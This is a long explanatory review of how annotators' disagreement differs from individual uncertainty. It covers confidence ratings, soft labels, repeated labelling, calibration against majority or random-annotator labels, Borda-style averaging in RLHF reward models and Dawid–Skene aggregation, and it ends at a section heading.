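A more basic problem is that the form asked people how confident they were that they had picked the correct label, and one of the labels was "neutral". One photograph showed two large dogs snarling, and the sentence called them pitbulls. Some annotators accepted this, some said the dogs weren't pitbulls, and some said they couldn't tell. Someone who can't tell the breed may still be completely sure that "neutral" is the right label, and so give a high rating with no idea whether the sentence is true.

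In other cases, the annotators do seem to have disagreed with some conviction. Another item showed a dog playing with a football, and the sentence said that the dog was happy. Three people chose neutral and two chose true, and each gave the same answer for the photograph as for the caption. The two assumed that a dog at play is happy, while the three thought that nobody can easily tell what a dog feels, a disagreement that a better photograph wouldn't settle.

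Showing annotators the photographs didn't reduce disagreement overall. Votes became less spread out for 63 items and more spread out for 85, and confidence hardly changed. For example, all five annotators agreed that the caption "A man, a gun, and a dog" wasn't enough to judge the statement that a hunter was posing with his dog. After they saw the photograph, two stayed neutral, two said the statement was false because the man was shooting and not posing, and one said it was true.

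### Are confidence ratings any good?

Researchers can also compare confidence ratings with the truth when it is known. In *A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images*, Humblot-Renaux, Ismiroglou and Pedersen (2026) asked 104 volunteers to outline objects in underwater photographs and rate their confidence in each outline from 0 to 100%. The same scenes had been photographed in clear, cloudy and very murky water, so the researchers could check the outlines against ones drawn from the clear pictures.

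In clear and moderately cloudy water, confidence was only weakly related to accuracy (Kendall's tau = 0.26). Leaving ties aside, the more confident of two outlines was also the more accurate one about 63% of the time. In the murkiest water, tau was −0.01, so confidence did not help tell good outlines from bad ones. People gave lower confidence ratings overall as the water got murkier, so they seem to have known that the task had become harder, but not which of their outlines were wrong.

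The share of annotators who included a given spot in an outline was a much better guide to where the objects were than an individual's confidence. So when a question has a right answer, a vote share can be more useful than asking each person how sure they are, although it didn't help with objects that nearly everyone missed.

The volunteers also used the scale in different ways. Some gave high confidence to everything in a clear picture, while others whose outlines were equally accurate used the whole range. Their confidence also depended on the order of the pictures. People who started with the murkiest water were about 55% confident on average in the outlines they drew for it, compared with about 30% in the other groups, although their outlines were worse than those of people who had seen clearer pictures first. Perhaps seeing a clear picture gave people a better idea of how much they were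 missing.

An earlier study, *dopanim* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2024), found that people were overconfident when labelling animals that look alike. Twenty people sorted about 10,500 photographs into 15 kinds of animal by setting a slider for each kind to show how likely it was. They were very confident in most of their answers, but only about 67% of the answers were right. Higher confidence went with higher accuracy, but at the top of the scale people were right less often than their ratings implied.

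Overconfidence is a serious problem if we want to know which animal is in the picture. It matters less for telling doubt from disagreement, because someone who is wrong and certain is still certain. Differences in how people use the scale are harder to correct for. Two people who are equally sure may give ratings of 70% and 95%, so a difference in ratings may not reflect a difference in certainty. Comparing each person's rating with their own average would remove some of these differences in scale use, but also any real tendency to be more or less sure than other people.

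### Asking for more than one answer

A confidence rating doesn't reveal what else the annotator was considering. Someone who is 60% sure that a picture shows a truck might think it could be a car, or might have no idea what else it could be.

Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, collected this information for 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a well-known set of small photographs in ten categories such as frogs, trucks and aeroplanes. An earlier project had asked about 51 people to choose one category for each image. Collins and colleagues recruited 248 people and had about six of them look at each image. They asked each person for

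- the most probable category, with a probability;
- the second most probable category, with a probability, if there was one;
- any categories that the image definitely didn't show.

They then divided any leftover probability equally among the other categories the person hadn't ruled out. Suppose someone gives "truck" 70% and "automobile" 20%, and rules out six of the other eight categories. The last two split the remaining 10%, so each gets 5%.

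Single votes would not show how confident each annotator was. Collins and colleagues point out that if every annotator thought the first category 51% likely and the second 49%, the vote would still be unanimous.

The two kinds of label were fairly similar, with a correlation of about 0.6 between the entropy of the averaged probabilities and the entropy of the earlier votes. When the earlier votes were more spread out, the averaged probabilities also tended to be lower for the top category and to leave more categories open. This fits the confidence ratings, in which people were less sure about items that divide a crowd. It is weaker evidence, though, because an average of six people's probabilities also flattens out if each person is sure of a different category. The formulas in the previous section could be applied to the dataset's roughly 6,200 individual answers to separate individual uncertainty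 from disagreement.

These probabilities are harder to interpret because the form asked people to consider how 100 other online workers might respond. This can produce labels that represent a crowd better, but it mixes a person's own certainty with a prediction about everyone else. Someone who is certain that a hand gesture is an insult, but expects 60 of the 100 workers to call it friendly, might reasonably give "friendly" a probability of 60%. If everyone in case A did this, their answers would look like those of the doubtful people in case B.

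The method is also slow. A typical annotator needed 32 seconds per image, compared with 1.8 seconds for a single vote in the earlier project. Six annotators therefore spent about 192 seconds on each image, roughly twice as long as 51 people voting once each. Collins and colleagues also warn that "50%" may not mean the same thing to everyone.

### Several labels, or "unsure"

Letting people choose several labels is quicker. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) did this in *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations* for 122 pairs of sentences, most of which came from an earlier study of disagreement. At least ten people judged each pair. Under the instructions, anyone who felt uncertain was to choose every label that might apply and explain each one.

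Annotators chose only one label in 83% of responses. Jiang and colleagues conclude that most annotators made clear judgments and much of the variation came from differences between people rather than individual doubt.

The 83% probably overstates how sure people were. "Can be either true or false" was one of the labels, so an unsure person could choose it alone. One annotator did this for a sentence about invisible planes and wrote "I'm not sure they are all it takes to fix certain issues". People also had a reason to stop at one label, since each extra label meant more explaining. The 53% of responses that Jiang and colleagues count as true or false might be a better figure for clear judgments, although some people who chose the middle label must have been sure of it.

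The explanations show that people sometimes disagreed because they were answering different questions. In one item, most pundits sided with George Stephanopoulos in arguing for air strikes, and annotators had to judge whether he had "a very large pundit following" because of that position. Some considered whether "most pundits" amounts to a very large following, and others whether the air strikes were the reason for it. Each person could be confident in their answer to the question they had in mind.

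In the digit study, *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, 480 annotators looked at pictures of single digits and marked each of the ten possible digits "yes", "no" or "unsure". About six people judged each picture. The researchers chose this format to make doubt easier to express without asking for numbers, because people are poor at giving numerical estimates and, when told to select everything that applies, tend to pick the first plausible option and neglect the rest. That second tendency is another reason to doubt the 83%.

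In one version of the resulting soft label, a "yes" counts as 1 and an "unsure" as 0.5, and each person's marks are scaled to add up to 100%. Someone who marks 4 "yes" and 9 "unsure" therefore gives 4 a probability of 1 / 1.5 ≈ 67% and 9 a probability of 33%. Besides the averaged label, the researchers keep the share of people who marked any digit "unsure". That second number can separate crowds that the average can't:

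| How people mark a picture | Averaged label for 4 and 9 | People who mark "unsure" |
|---|---|---|
| Half say yes to 4 only, half say yes to 9 only | 50/50 | 0% |
| Everyone marks both 4 and 9 unsure | 50/50 | 100% |
| Everyone says yes to both 4 and 9 | 50/50 | 0% |

The first two rows are the digit versions of cases A and B, with an even split. The last row shows that the extra number isn't always enough, because people who all think the picture is both a good 4 and a good 9 get the same summary as two groups who each see only one digit.

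On average, 14% of annotators marked something "unsure" for ordinary handwritten digits, compared with 42% for pictures that a computer had made by blending two digits. The blended pictures were meant to be ambiguous, and answers varied for 81% of them, yet more than half of the annotators typically expressed no doubt. The format loses some detail, since someone who leans 90% towards a 4 and someone who leans 55% might make the same marks. People may also differ in how much doubt they need to feel before choosing "unsure".

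When an item has many ratings, their distribution is another clue. If everyone shares one view and strays from it only by accident, ratings on a scale should cluster around one point. Two peaks suggest two views. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found early evidence of this in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), where the ratings for some sentence pairs had more than one peak. But if each person rates an item only once, the peaks don't show whether that person would give a similar rating again. A crowd looking at a Necker cube would also produce two peaks, even though each person can see the cube both ways.

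### Asking again

Researchers often report how well annotators agree with each other, but less often whether each annotator gives the same item the same label twice. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) argue for measuring both, since repeated labels from the same person show whether a label is stable.

In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification*, Sanders, Kriz and colleagues (2022) compared annotators' ratings with their own earlier ratings and with other people's. Annotators rated how likely it was, from 0 to 100%, that a still image came from an online video of a certain kind of event, such as a wedding. Five months later, five of the most active annotators rated 60 of their images again. The average rank correlation, which compares the order in which people placed the images, was 0.788 between a person's old and new ratings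 and 0.673 between different people.

People therefore matched themselves better than they matched each other, but not by much. We can get a rough idea of what the two figures imply by treating each rating as the sum of a view that everyone shares, a lasting personal view of that image, and something that changes from one occasion to the next. Different people have only the shared part in common, so it accounts for about 0.673 of the variance. The same person on two occasions has the shared and personal parts in common, which leaves

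0.788 − 0.673 = 0.115

for lasting personal views and 1 − 0.788 = 0.212 for change over time. Of the variation between people's ratings of one image, about 0.115 / (0.115 + 0.212) ≈ 35% was lasting and the other 65% was not. The equivalent figure for the dress was about 80%.

Asking for probabilities only once can exaggerate lasting differences between people. A single round of these ratings would have made those differences look almost three times as large as they were, because most of the apparent difference would have disappeared or changed on a second try. The estimate depends on only five people, however, and correlations ignore some lasting differences. For example, they would miss that someone always rates images 20 points higher than everyone else, because the order of the images would stay the same.

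### When a changed answer isn't doubt

Collins and colleagues also repeated two images within each batch of 27 and found no significant variation in people's answers. But people could easily have remembered their first answers within a batch, so a gap of five months is a much harder test of consistency.

When annotators label the same texts twice with a long gap in between, their answers may change for reasons other than doubt. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compares people's labels for the same texts before and after a long task of spotting social influence techniques. If practice makes annotators better at this, some will change their answers because they have learned something. Counting those changes as doubt would make the annotators look less sure than they were on either occasion.

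How we score repeated answers also affects how consistent an annotator appears. The expert who labelled Sumerian myths for Shvets agreed poorly with their own earlier labels. In two of the three myths, however, the expert went through much the same sequence of story roles each time but often started a role one step earlier or later. These shifts were 2.5 and 1.8 times as common as chance would predict. A line-by-line comparison counts every shifted line as a changed label, even though the expert may have kept much the same view of the story. Shvets noticed this pattern before designing the test for it, and it comes from one reader, so it remains a possibility to check elsewhere.

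Consistency seems worth measuring. In the animal study, people who gave the same answers when they saw the same images again also tended to be more accurate, and the correlation was strong. Consistent people can still be wrong, since a person who has learned the wrong name for a bird will use it every time.

### Do people stand by their labels?

Chew and colleagues analysed a dataset with an unusual second round of annotation. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and wrote a reason for each label. Two months later, the same four judged whether each of the labels and reasons, including their own, was valid, without being told whose they were. We can therefore measure how often people reject their own earlier answers.

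A typical annotator's odds of rejecting their own answer were about 0.08, a probability of about 7%. This estimate is very uncertain because it comes from only four people, with a range of about 2% to 21%. The odds depended much more on the annotator than on the sentences. They were about 3.3 times the average for an annotator one standard deviation above average, but only about 1.05 times for a pair of sentences one standard deviation above average.

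Chew and colleagues conclude that the disagreement in this dataset mainly reflects stable tendencies of the annotators rather than a shared difficulty with certain items. That goes a little further than this result, which shows that some people take back their answers more often than others, but not that they lean towards different labels. Those who take back more answers may be less sure, less careful or stricter on a second look. When the researchers instead counted a label as an error if it differed from the group's consensus, errors varied more between sentences (standard deviation 0.74 on the model's scale) than between annotators (0.30).

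Their results for ambiguous sentences are more informative. The odds of departing from the consensus were about nine times as high for ambiguous items as for others, but the odds that people would reject their own answers were about a third lower. We would expect this if the people who disagreed were confident in their labels. However, the researchers used the labels to decide which items were ambiguous, so some of the ninefold difference follows from how they defined ambiguity. Also, if a sentence can reasonably be read in several ways, almost any reason for a label will look acceptable later, even to someone who was unsure when writing it.

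Chew and colleagues also looked at who accepted whose answers. The typical acceptance rate was about 90%, but some judges were much stricter than others, and some pairs accepted each other's answers more or less often than their general strictness would predict. They see this as a sign that some annotators share a way of reading. However, in four of the 16 pairings analyzed, people judged their own answers. If people find their own reasoning more convincing, that would produce some of the same pattern.

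The researchers also acknowledge that four annotators and one task provide limited support for claims about people in general. With so few people, the model may not cleanly separate the effects of annotators, items and pairings. Two people might also agree because they use the same shortcut or learned from the same examples, so the researchers call their method evidence for genuine differences of interpretation, not proof. The second round was also easier than labelling the sentences again from scratch, and a person can accept an old answer as reasonable even if they would choose a different one today.

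## What happens when models are trained and scored on averaged labels?

A classifier usually outputs a probability for each category, and training adjusts it to reduce a penalty called the loss. The most common choice is the cross-entropy loss,

L = −Σ pᵢ log₂ qᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the label gives to category i and qᵢ is the model's probability for it. (Software normally uses natural logarithms, which changes only the units.)

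Suppose 60 annotators call a hand gesture in a photograph friendly and 40 call it insulting, and a model gives "friendly" probability q. If the target is the vote share, the loss is −0.6 log₂ q − 0.4 log₂(1 − q). Its slope is proportional to −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), which is zero at q = 0.6. If the target is the majority label, the loss is −log₂ q, which keeps falling as q approaches 1.

| Model's probability for "friendly" | Loss against the vote share | Loss against the majority label |
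|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.97 bits | 0.74 bits |
| 90% | 1.42 bits | 0.15 bits |
| 99% | 2.67 bits | 0.01 bits |

The training targets are the same in case A, where sixty people are certain of one answer and forty of the other, as in case B, where everyone is 60% sure of the first answer. Training on vote shares pulls the model's output towards 60%, and training on majority labels pulls it towards certainty, but we can't learn from either output how sure any person is.

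Training on majority labels also makes the model's output depend on the number of annotators. Suppose a dataset contains many photographs that the model can't tell apart, and 60% of the population would label each one "friendly". With five annotators per photograph, "friendly" is the majority label for about 68% of the photographs, so the loss is lowest when the model outputs 68%. With 101 annotators, that figure rises to about 98%. Hiring more annotators would therefore make the model more confident, even though people would agree no more than before.

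Label smoothing, a common remedy for overconfidence, moves a small amount of probability from the majority label to the other categories. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) points out that this amount is the same for every item, so it carries no information about how the annotators split. An item with a 99/1 vote gets the same target as one with a 60/40 vote.

### Training on the votes

Much of the evidence for training on vote shares comes from CIFAR-10H, a dataset of single votes that Collins and colleagues later compared with people's stated probabilities. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) built the dataset by collecting 511,400 votes on 10,000 tiny photographs from 2,571 people on Mechanical Turk.

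They argued that even wrong votes are informative. If some people take a blurry cat for a dog and nobody takes it for a truck, a network can learn that the picture is more like a dog than a truck, which a single label leaves out.

The researchers trained eight kinds of network on both the vote shares and the usual single labels. On other photographs from the same collection, training on vote shares raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5%. On a harder test, which included ibexes that the networks were supposed to class as deer, it raised accuracy from 49.4% to 51.4%. Networks trained on vote shares were also much less confident when they were wrong, and only slightly less confident when they were right.

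These are modest but useful gains at recognising objects, and they don't depend on why the votes split. The title attributes them to "human uncertainty", but each person voted only once on each image, so the data can't show how much of the spread came from uncertainty. Doubt is plausible, since the pictures were only 32 pixels wide. Some of the spread probably also came from slips, since the instructions asked people to work as quickly and accurately as possible.

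*Distributions In, Distributions Out* reports a similar comparison on three datasets. It measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the model's loss against the vote shares minus the lowest possible loss. For a model that gives "friendly" 90% on the 60/40 photograph, the divergence is 1.42 − 0.97 = 0.45 bits.

| Dataset | Divergence after training on majority labels | Divergence after training on vote shares | Reduction |
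|---|---|---|---|
| Hard images from CIFAR-10H | 0.596 | 0.406 | 32% |
| Natural language inference | 0.367 | 0.319 | 13% |
| Politeness of messages | 0.430 | 0.361 | 16% |

The three reductions average about 20%. The abstract gives the average as 32%, but that is the figure for the images alone. All three are too large to be due to chance, and accuracy either rose or stayed about the same.

The paper also measures the correlation between the entropy of the model's output and the entropy of the votes. Training on vote shares raised this correlation by 61% on average. Most of that average increase comes from the language inference data, where the correlation rose from 0.13 to 0.28. Even at 0.28, the model's entropy accounted for only about 8% of the variation in vote entropy.

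### Does the model learn people's doubt?

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* goes further and describes the spread of votes as "genuine epistemic uncertainty", which comes from a lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more information. Neither of the paper's measures can test this claim. A model that matched the votes perfectly on a set of case A photographs would get the best possible score on both measures, even though the annotators had no doubt about their labels.

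A better test would compare the model's entropy with annotators' stated confidence. The two would probably be related, but the annotators in Riedler and colleagues' study were still fairly confident when they disagreed, so a model that outputs 60/40 would often understate such annotators' confidence.

Researchers also disagree about what kind of uncertainty a split vote represents. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls it aleatoric, meaning that more information can't reduce it, as do Baan and colleagues (2024). Votes can't settle this because they don't show whether annotators had any doubt that more information could remove.

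A model may also output 60/40 when it has learned little about photographs of that kind, which makes the output even harder to interpret. Baan and colleagues therefore recommend using the output probabilities to represent the variation in people's answers and estimating the chance of a model error separately.

### Showing the model one vote at a time

In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) used CIFAR-10H to test whether training on individual votes works better than training on averaged labels. In one method, they drew a new hard label for each image on every pass through the data, with probabilities equal to the vote shares. The gesture photograph would be labeled "friendly" on about 60% of passes and "insulting" on the rest.

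On average, this trains the model in the same way as the vote share does. Suppose the model currently gives "friendly" 80%. With the vote share as the target, the slope of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for "friendly" is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, in natural-log units. With a single vote, the slope is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 if the vote is "friendly" and 0.8 if it is "insulting". The average is

0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.2.

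The individual steps are noisier, but they have the same average direction.

The results were nearly identical too. The loss against the full vote shares was 0.505 when training on sampled votes and 0.510 when training on the vote shares themselves, compared with 0.728 for majority labels. The sampled labels had to keep changing, because the loss rose from 0.503 to 0.669 when the researchers kept each one for 50 passes before drawing another.

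With only 5 to 50 votes per image, the hard-label methods did slightly better than vote shares in all 12 comparisons. This may be because a vote share from five people is a poor estimate of the population's, and training on it encourages the model to fit the error. But each comparison used only five runs, and the vote-share model did worse with 50 votes than with 25, which suggests chance had a noticeable effect.

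*Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) supports this with a wider comparison of 14 training methods on six datasets. Two of the simplest methods did best overall: training on vote shares, and treating each annotator's label as a separate example.

Keeping individual votes in the training data doesn't by itself preserve the differences between people. If the data doesn't identify who gave each vote, the model is trained on conflicting labels for the same photograph and learns to predict their average, so case A and case B still produce the same model.

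### Scoring confidence against a majority vote

Averaged labels also cause problems when researchers test whether a model's confidence is justified. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers group items by the probability the model gives its top answer, then compare the average probability in each group with the share of answers that were right. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by group size.

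Suppose a model gives its top answer 90% on 50 photographs and is right on 45 of them. On another 50 it gives 60% and is right on 40. Then

ECE = 0.5 × |0.90 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.80 − 0.60| = 0.10.

The model is well calibrated on the first group and underconfident on the second.

In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan and colleagues argue that expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't work when "right" means matching the majority label. Suppose 100 photographs each split annotators 60/40. A model that outputs exactly 60/40 picks the majority answer every time, so its accuracy is 100%, its confidence is 60%, and its ECE is 0.4. A model that is completely certain of the majority answer gets a perfect ECE of zero.

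They found the same problem in the language inference data that Nie and colleagues collected from 100 annotators per item. A perfect predictor of the vote shares had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, a standard language model. They then adjusted RoBERTa with temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a number T before turning them into probabilities. Its ECE fell to 0.03, close to the ideal of 0, but its predictions of how people would vote barely improved. Their average distance from the vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

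The usual measure is correct if the event we want to predict is "most of the 100 annotators will say friendly". A model that has correctly learned that the population splits 60/40 should be about 97% sure of that event, so 60% is underconfident. But it is a mistake to use this measure to judge how well the model represents the annotators.

### Scoring against a random annotator

Tao and colleagues keep ECE but change what counts as right. They draw a label at random from each item's votes, calculate the error, and average the result over 100 such draws. This reverses the scores for the 60/40 photographs:

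| Model's probability for the majority answer | ECE against majority labels | ECE against a random annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 0 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.4 |

They also show that calibrating a model against majority labels can worsen its calibration against a random annotator. In a simulation, annotators split 70/30 in a third of the area covered by the categories and agreed everywhere else. Temperature scaling on majority labels reduced the usual expected calibration error (ECE) from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the error against a random annotator from 6.26% to 9.64%. The fitted temperature was 0.62, which would raise an 80% probability in a two-way choice to about 90%.

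For one network on CIFAR-10H, temperature scaling gave T = 2.03 when fitted to majority labels and T = 3.18 when fitted to vote shares. In a two-way choice, these temperatures would reduce an initial probability of 99% to about 91% and 81%, respectively. The network's error against a random annotator was 4.29% with the majority-label temperature and 1.51% with the vote-share temperature.

Across all tests, some of which used simulated skin-disease annotations, the best overall method cut this error by 55% to 87% compared with ordinary temperature scaling. That method uses vote shares and a more flexible adjustment. On the two datasets with real votes, the reduction was 71% to 84%. Setting the temperature with one randomly chosen vote per item worked about as well as using the full vote shares, because errors in individual votes average out over thousands of items. Even a version that used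 only majority labels and the model's own average confidence reduced the error considerably.

This seems a sound way to calibrate a model that has to predict what a random person will answer. But it groups items, so it can hide large errors. Suppose a model gives "friendly" 60% on every photograph, but annotators split 90/10 on half of them and 30/70 on the other half. Annotators choose "friendly" 60% of the time overall, so the ECE is zero, although the model is off by 30 percentage points on every photograph. That is why Baan and colleagues prefer to compare the model with the votes on each item. Tao and colleagues also report item-by-item scores.

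Kurniawan and colleagues propose an easily interpreted score for each item. It adds up, over all categories, the smaller of the vote share and the model's probability. If annotators split 60/40 on a photograph and a model outputs 90/10, the model scores 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, meaning it got 70% of the votes right.

When a question has a right answer, a model that matches the annotators' votes may still give the wrong confidence. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) examines when an option's vote share equals the chance that it is correct. For this to hold, options chosen by 60% of annotators would have to be right 60% of the time. But by Condorcet's theorem, if 100 independent annotators are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right far more often than that. The vote share would then greatly understate the chance that the majority's answer is correct, and so would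 a model that predicted the votes perfectly.

### Do models hesitate where people disagree?

Models trained on single labels poorly predict where people disagree. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compared the uncertainty of eight vision models with the entropy of human votes. The correlations were 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and 0.41 to 0.55 on a set of photographs of facial expressions.

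Their most striking figure, that all eight models agreed while the human annotators "divided" on 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H images, is less informative. The researchers counted an image as divided if even one of about 51 people disagreed with the rest. If every person and every model independently mislabeled 2% of images, 51 people would be unanimous about 36% of the time and eight models about 85% of the time. The actual figures were 35.7% and 83.5%, so the difference in group size could account for almost the whole gap. Most of the models also chose the correct label on all but eight of these 5,044 images.

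The facial expressions are a fairer test, because each picture had at most ten human votes. The models agreed and people didn't on 33.5% of those pictures. Singh and Pakrashi write that people would ask for expert review of such items, but a split vote doesn't show that any voter wanted help. They suggest collecting a confidence score from each annotator in future work, which would help show who wanted it.

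### One score for people with opposed tastes

Developers of chatbots also average people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers and pick the one they prefer. A reward model then learns a score r for each answer, usually by assuming that

P(people prefer a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Training then adjusts the chatbot to give answers with high scores. The reward model usually has one set of scores for everyone, so if people disagree, it has to combine their preferences somehow.

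*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a standard reward model trained on different people's pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, which is the share of people who prefer an answer to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair and no restriction on the scores the model can assign.

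*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short version of the argument. When the loss is at its minimum, the model's average predicted winning rate for each answer must equal the actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted winning rate, so ranking the answers by score must give the same order as ranking them by actual winning rate.

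Suppose a chatbot recommends a dinner, and its users have these preferences:

| | 60% of users | 40% of users |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite | steak | tofu stew |
| Second | cheese sandwich | cheese sandwich |
| Third | dry toast | dry toast |
| Last | tofu stew | steak |

Sixty percent of users prefer steak to each of the other dinners, so its winning rate is 60%. For the sandwich, 40% prefer it to steak, 60% to tofu stew and 100% to toast, which averages to a winning rate of 67%. Tofu stew gets 40% and toast gets 33%. The reward model therefore ranks the sandwich first, although it is nobody's favourite and most users would rather have steak. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that a Borda ranking can pass over an option that beats every other one head to head, as steak does here.

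The fitted scores are about 0.54 for the sandwich, 0.32 for steak, −0.32 for tofu stew and −0.54 for toast. They imply that 55% of users prefer the sandwich to steak, when only 40% do. So a single set of scores can fail to reproduce even the vote shares. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) notes more generally that a type of model may fit every individual's choices but not the population's.

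Whether the sandwich is a bad choice depends on how much people like it. If everyone rates their favourite 10 out of 10, the sandwich 3, toast 2 and their least favourite 0, average enjoyment is 6 for steak, 4 for tofu stew and 3 for the sandwich. If everyone rates the sandwich 8 instead, it is the best single dinner. The comparisons are identical in both cases because they record only which option each person prefers. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average enjoyment from such data, however much of it there is.

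The ranking also depends on which alternatives people see. Without toast on the list, steak would win 60% of its comparisons and the sandwich 50%, so steak would come first. Halpern and colleagues describe a related problem with chatbots, which often generate many versions of the same answer. Adding near-copies of one answer can change the scores of the others, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

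Taking a majority vote on each pair before training gives a different result. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the reward model then ranks answers by how many of these votes they win. Steak wins all three of its votes, the sandwich two, toast one and tofu stew none. The chatbot would recommend steak to everyone, including the 40% who like it least, and would rank tofu stew, their favourite, last.

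*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests that Borda-style averaging could help explain why some chatbots feel like "the safe average". This is plausible, but the theorem doesn't show how much of any real chatbot's blandness comes from averaging rather than from other parts of its training.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found that mixing labelling standards changes which answers a reward model favours. They used a dataset in which people chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half. They then tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained on the helpfulness comparisons preferred the harmful answer 52% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained on the harmlessness comparisons and 25% for one trained on both.

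They also trained a model that learns a range of possible scores for each answer. When they judged answers by the low end of the range, the best version scored the harmful answer higher only 13% of the time. A wide range is a sign that the comparisons conflict, but it doesn't show why, because in their framework one person's inconsistent judgments can widen the range just as two groups with opposite views can.

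In theory, the loss to users can be large. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) compares the best possible average user satisfaction with the average under a training method. In the worst case, the ratio between the two can grow exponentially with how closely people's choices follow their preferences, or have no limit. Nash learning, which works directly from pairwise preferences instead of scoring each answer, has a much better worst case. These guarantees cover extreme situations, so they don't measure how much a typical user loses.

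### When the average is what we need

For some tasks, the average is the right number to use. If a pollster wants to know how many of 1,000 people will call the gesture friendly, the best forecast is 600 in both case A and case B. Likewise, if a website shows the photograph to a visitor about whom nothing is known, the best estimate of the probability that the visitor will answer "friendly" is 60%. A model trained on vote shares is a sensible choice for both tasks, as long as the annotators resemble the people whose answers it predicts.

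Averaging labels can also be a way of making a decision. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who stand in for a system's designers, annotators who provide evidence about a question, and annotators who have the authority to decide because they represent a wider population. If a representative panel is choosing one rule for everybody, its vote share is the result of an election, and a hesitant vote may reasonably count as much as a confident one.

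For the website, the average is no longer the best forecast once the visitor has answered. If someone calls the gesture insulting and sees the same photograph again a month later, the chance that they give the same answer is 100% in case A and still 40% in case B.

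## Which ways of combining labels keep the differences between people?

Majority votes and vote shares give every annotator equal weight. The best-known alternative gives more weight to annotators who seem more accurate. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate the error rates of people who fill in patients' records, even when nobody knows the right answers.

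### One truth per item

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that each item has one true category and that each annotator has a fixed error table, which gives the probability θⱼ(k, l) that annotator j answers l when the truth is k. It also assumes that annotators' answers are independent given the true category, so two people who make the same mistake do so by coincidence.

The estimation goes in a loop:

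1. Guess the true label of every item, for example from the vote shares.
2. Compare each annotator's answers with the current guesses to fill in that person's error table, and count how common each category is (πₖ).
3. Use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each category for each item: P(truth is k | labels) ∝ πₖ × the product of θⱼ(k, yⱼ) over the annotators who labelled it, where yⱼ is annotator j's answer.
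4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which taking annotators' error rates into account overturns the majority vote. Category 1 is the truth for 20% of items and category 2 for 80%. Two annotators label an item 1 and a third labels it 2. The first two wrongly answer 1 for 40% and 30% of the items that are really 2, while the third wrongly answers 2 for only 10% of the items that are really 1. Multiplying each category's overall frequency by the probabilities of the three answers gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975 for category 1 and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768 for category 2. Category 1 therefore has a probability of only 11%, even though two of the three annotators chose it.

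The model also gives no weight to spammers' answers. If someone answers 1 for 90% of items whatever the truth is, their answer multiplies the probabilities of both categories by the same number, which cancels out. Someone who is always wrong is as informative as someone who is always right, provided there aren't too many who are always wrong.

This approach works well when each item has a correct label. Passonneau and Carpenter used the model to label the meanings of 45 words in sentences, combining labels from up to 25 online workers per sentence. Most of the resulting labels had a high probability, even for words on which trained annotators had shown low agreement.

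A model that estimates each annotator's accuracy goes wrong when annotators disagree because they hold different views. Suppose ten people label a large set of gesture photographs. Six share one understanding of gestures and four share another, and apart from rare slips everyone is sure of every answer. The groups agree on 70% of the photographs and differ on 30%. Because the six outnumber the four, the data fit best if the six are right. The model will therefore estimate the six's accuracy at about 0.99 and the other four's at about 0.70.

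Now take a photograph that the six call friendly and the four call insulting. If the two categories are equally common and errors are equally likely in both directions, the log-odds of "friendly" are

6 × ln(0.99 / 0.01) − 4 × ln(0.70 / 0.30) ≈ 27.6 − 3.4 ≈ 24.

That equals odds of about 30 billion to one. None of the ten people doubts their own label for this photograph, but they disagree with each other. The 60/40 vote share makes them look unsure, and Dawid–Skene makes them look as if they agree.

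The accuracies also depend on who happened to sign up. If three more people from the smaller group signed up, they would outnumber the others seven to six, and the model would reverse its label for every contested photograph even though nobody's opinion or competence had changed.

The model's false assumption is that people make mistakes independently. If four people each made independent mistakes on 30% of photographs, all four would be wrong together on 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%, of them. Here all four disagree with the six on nearly 30%. This pattern is visible in the individual answers, but the model cannot represent it. Torrance (1994) described the same distortion in medical testing, where observers who make the same mistakes look more accurate than they are, and independent observers look less accurate.

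### One truth per group

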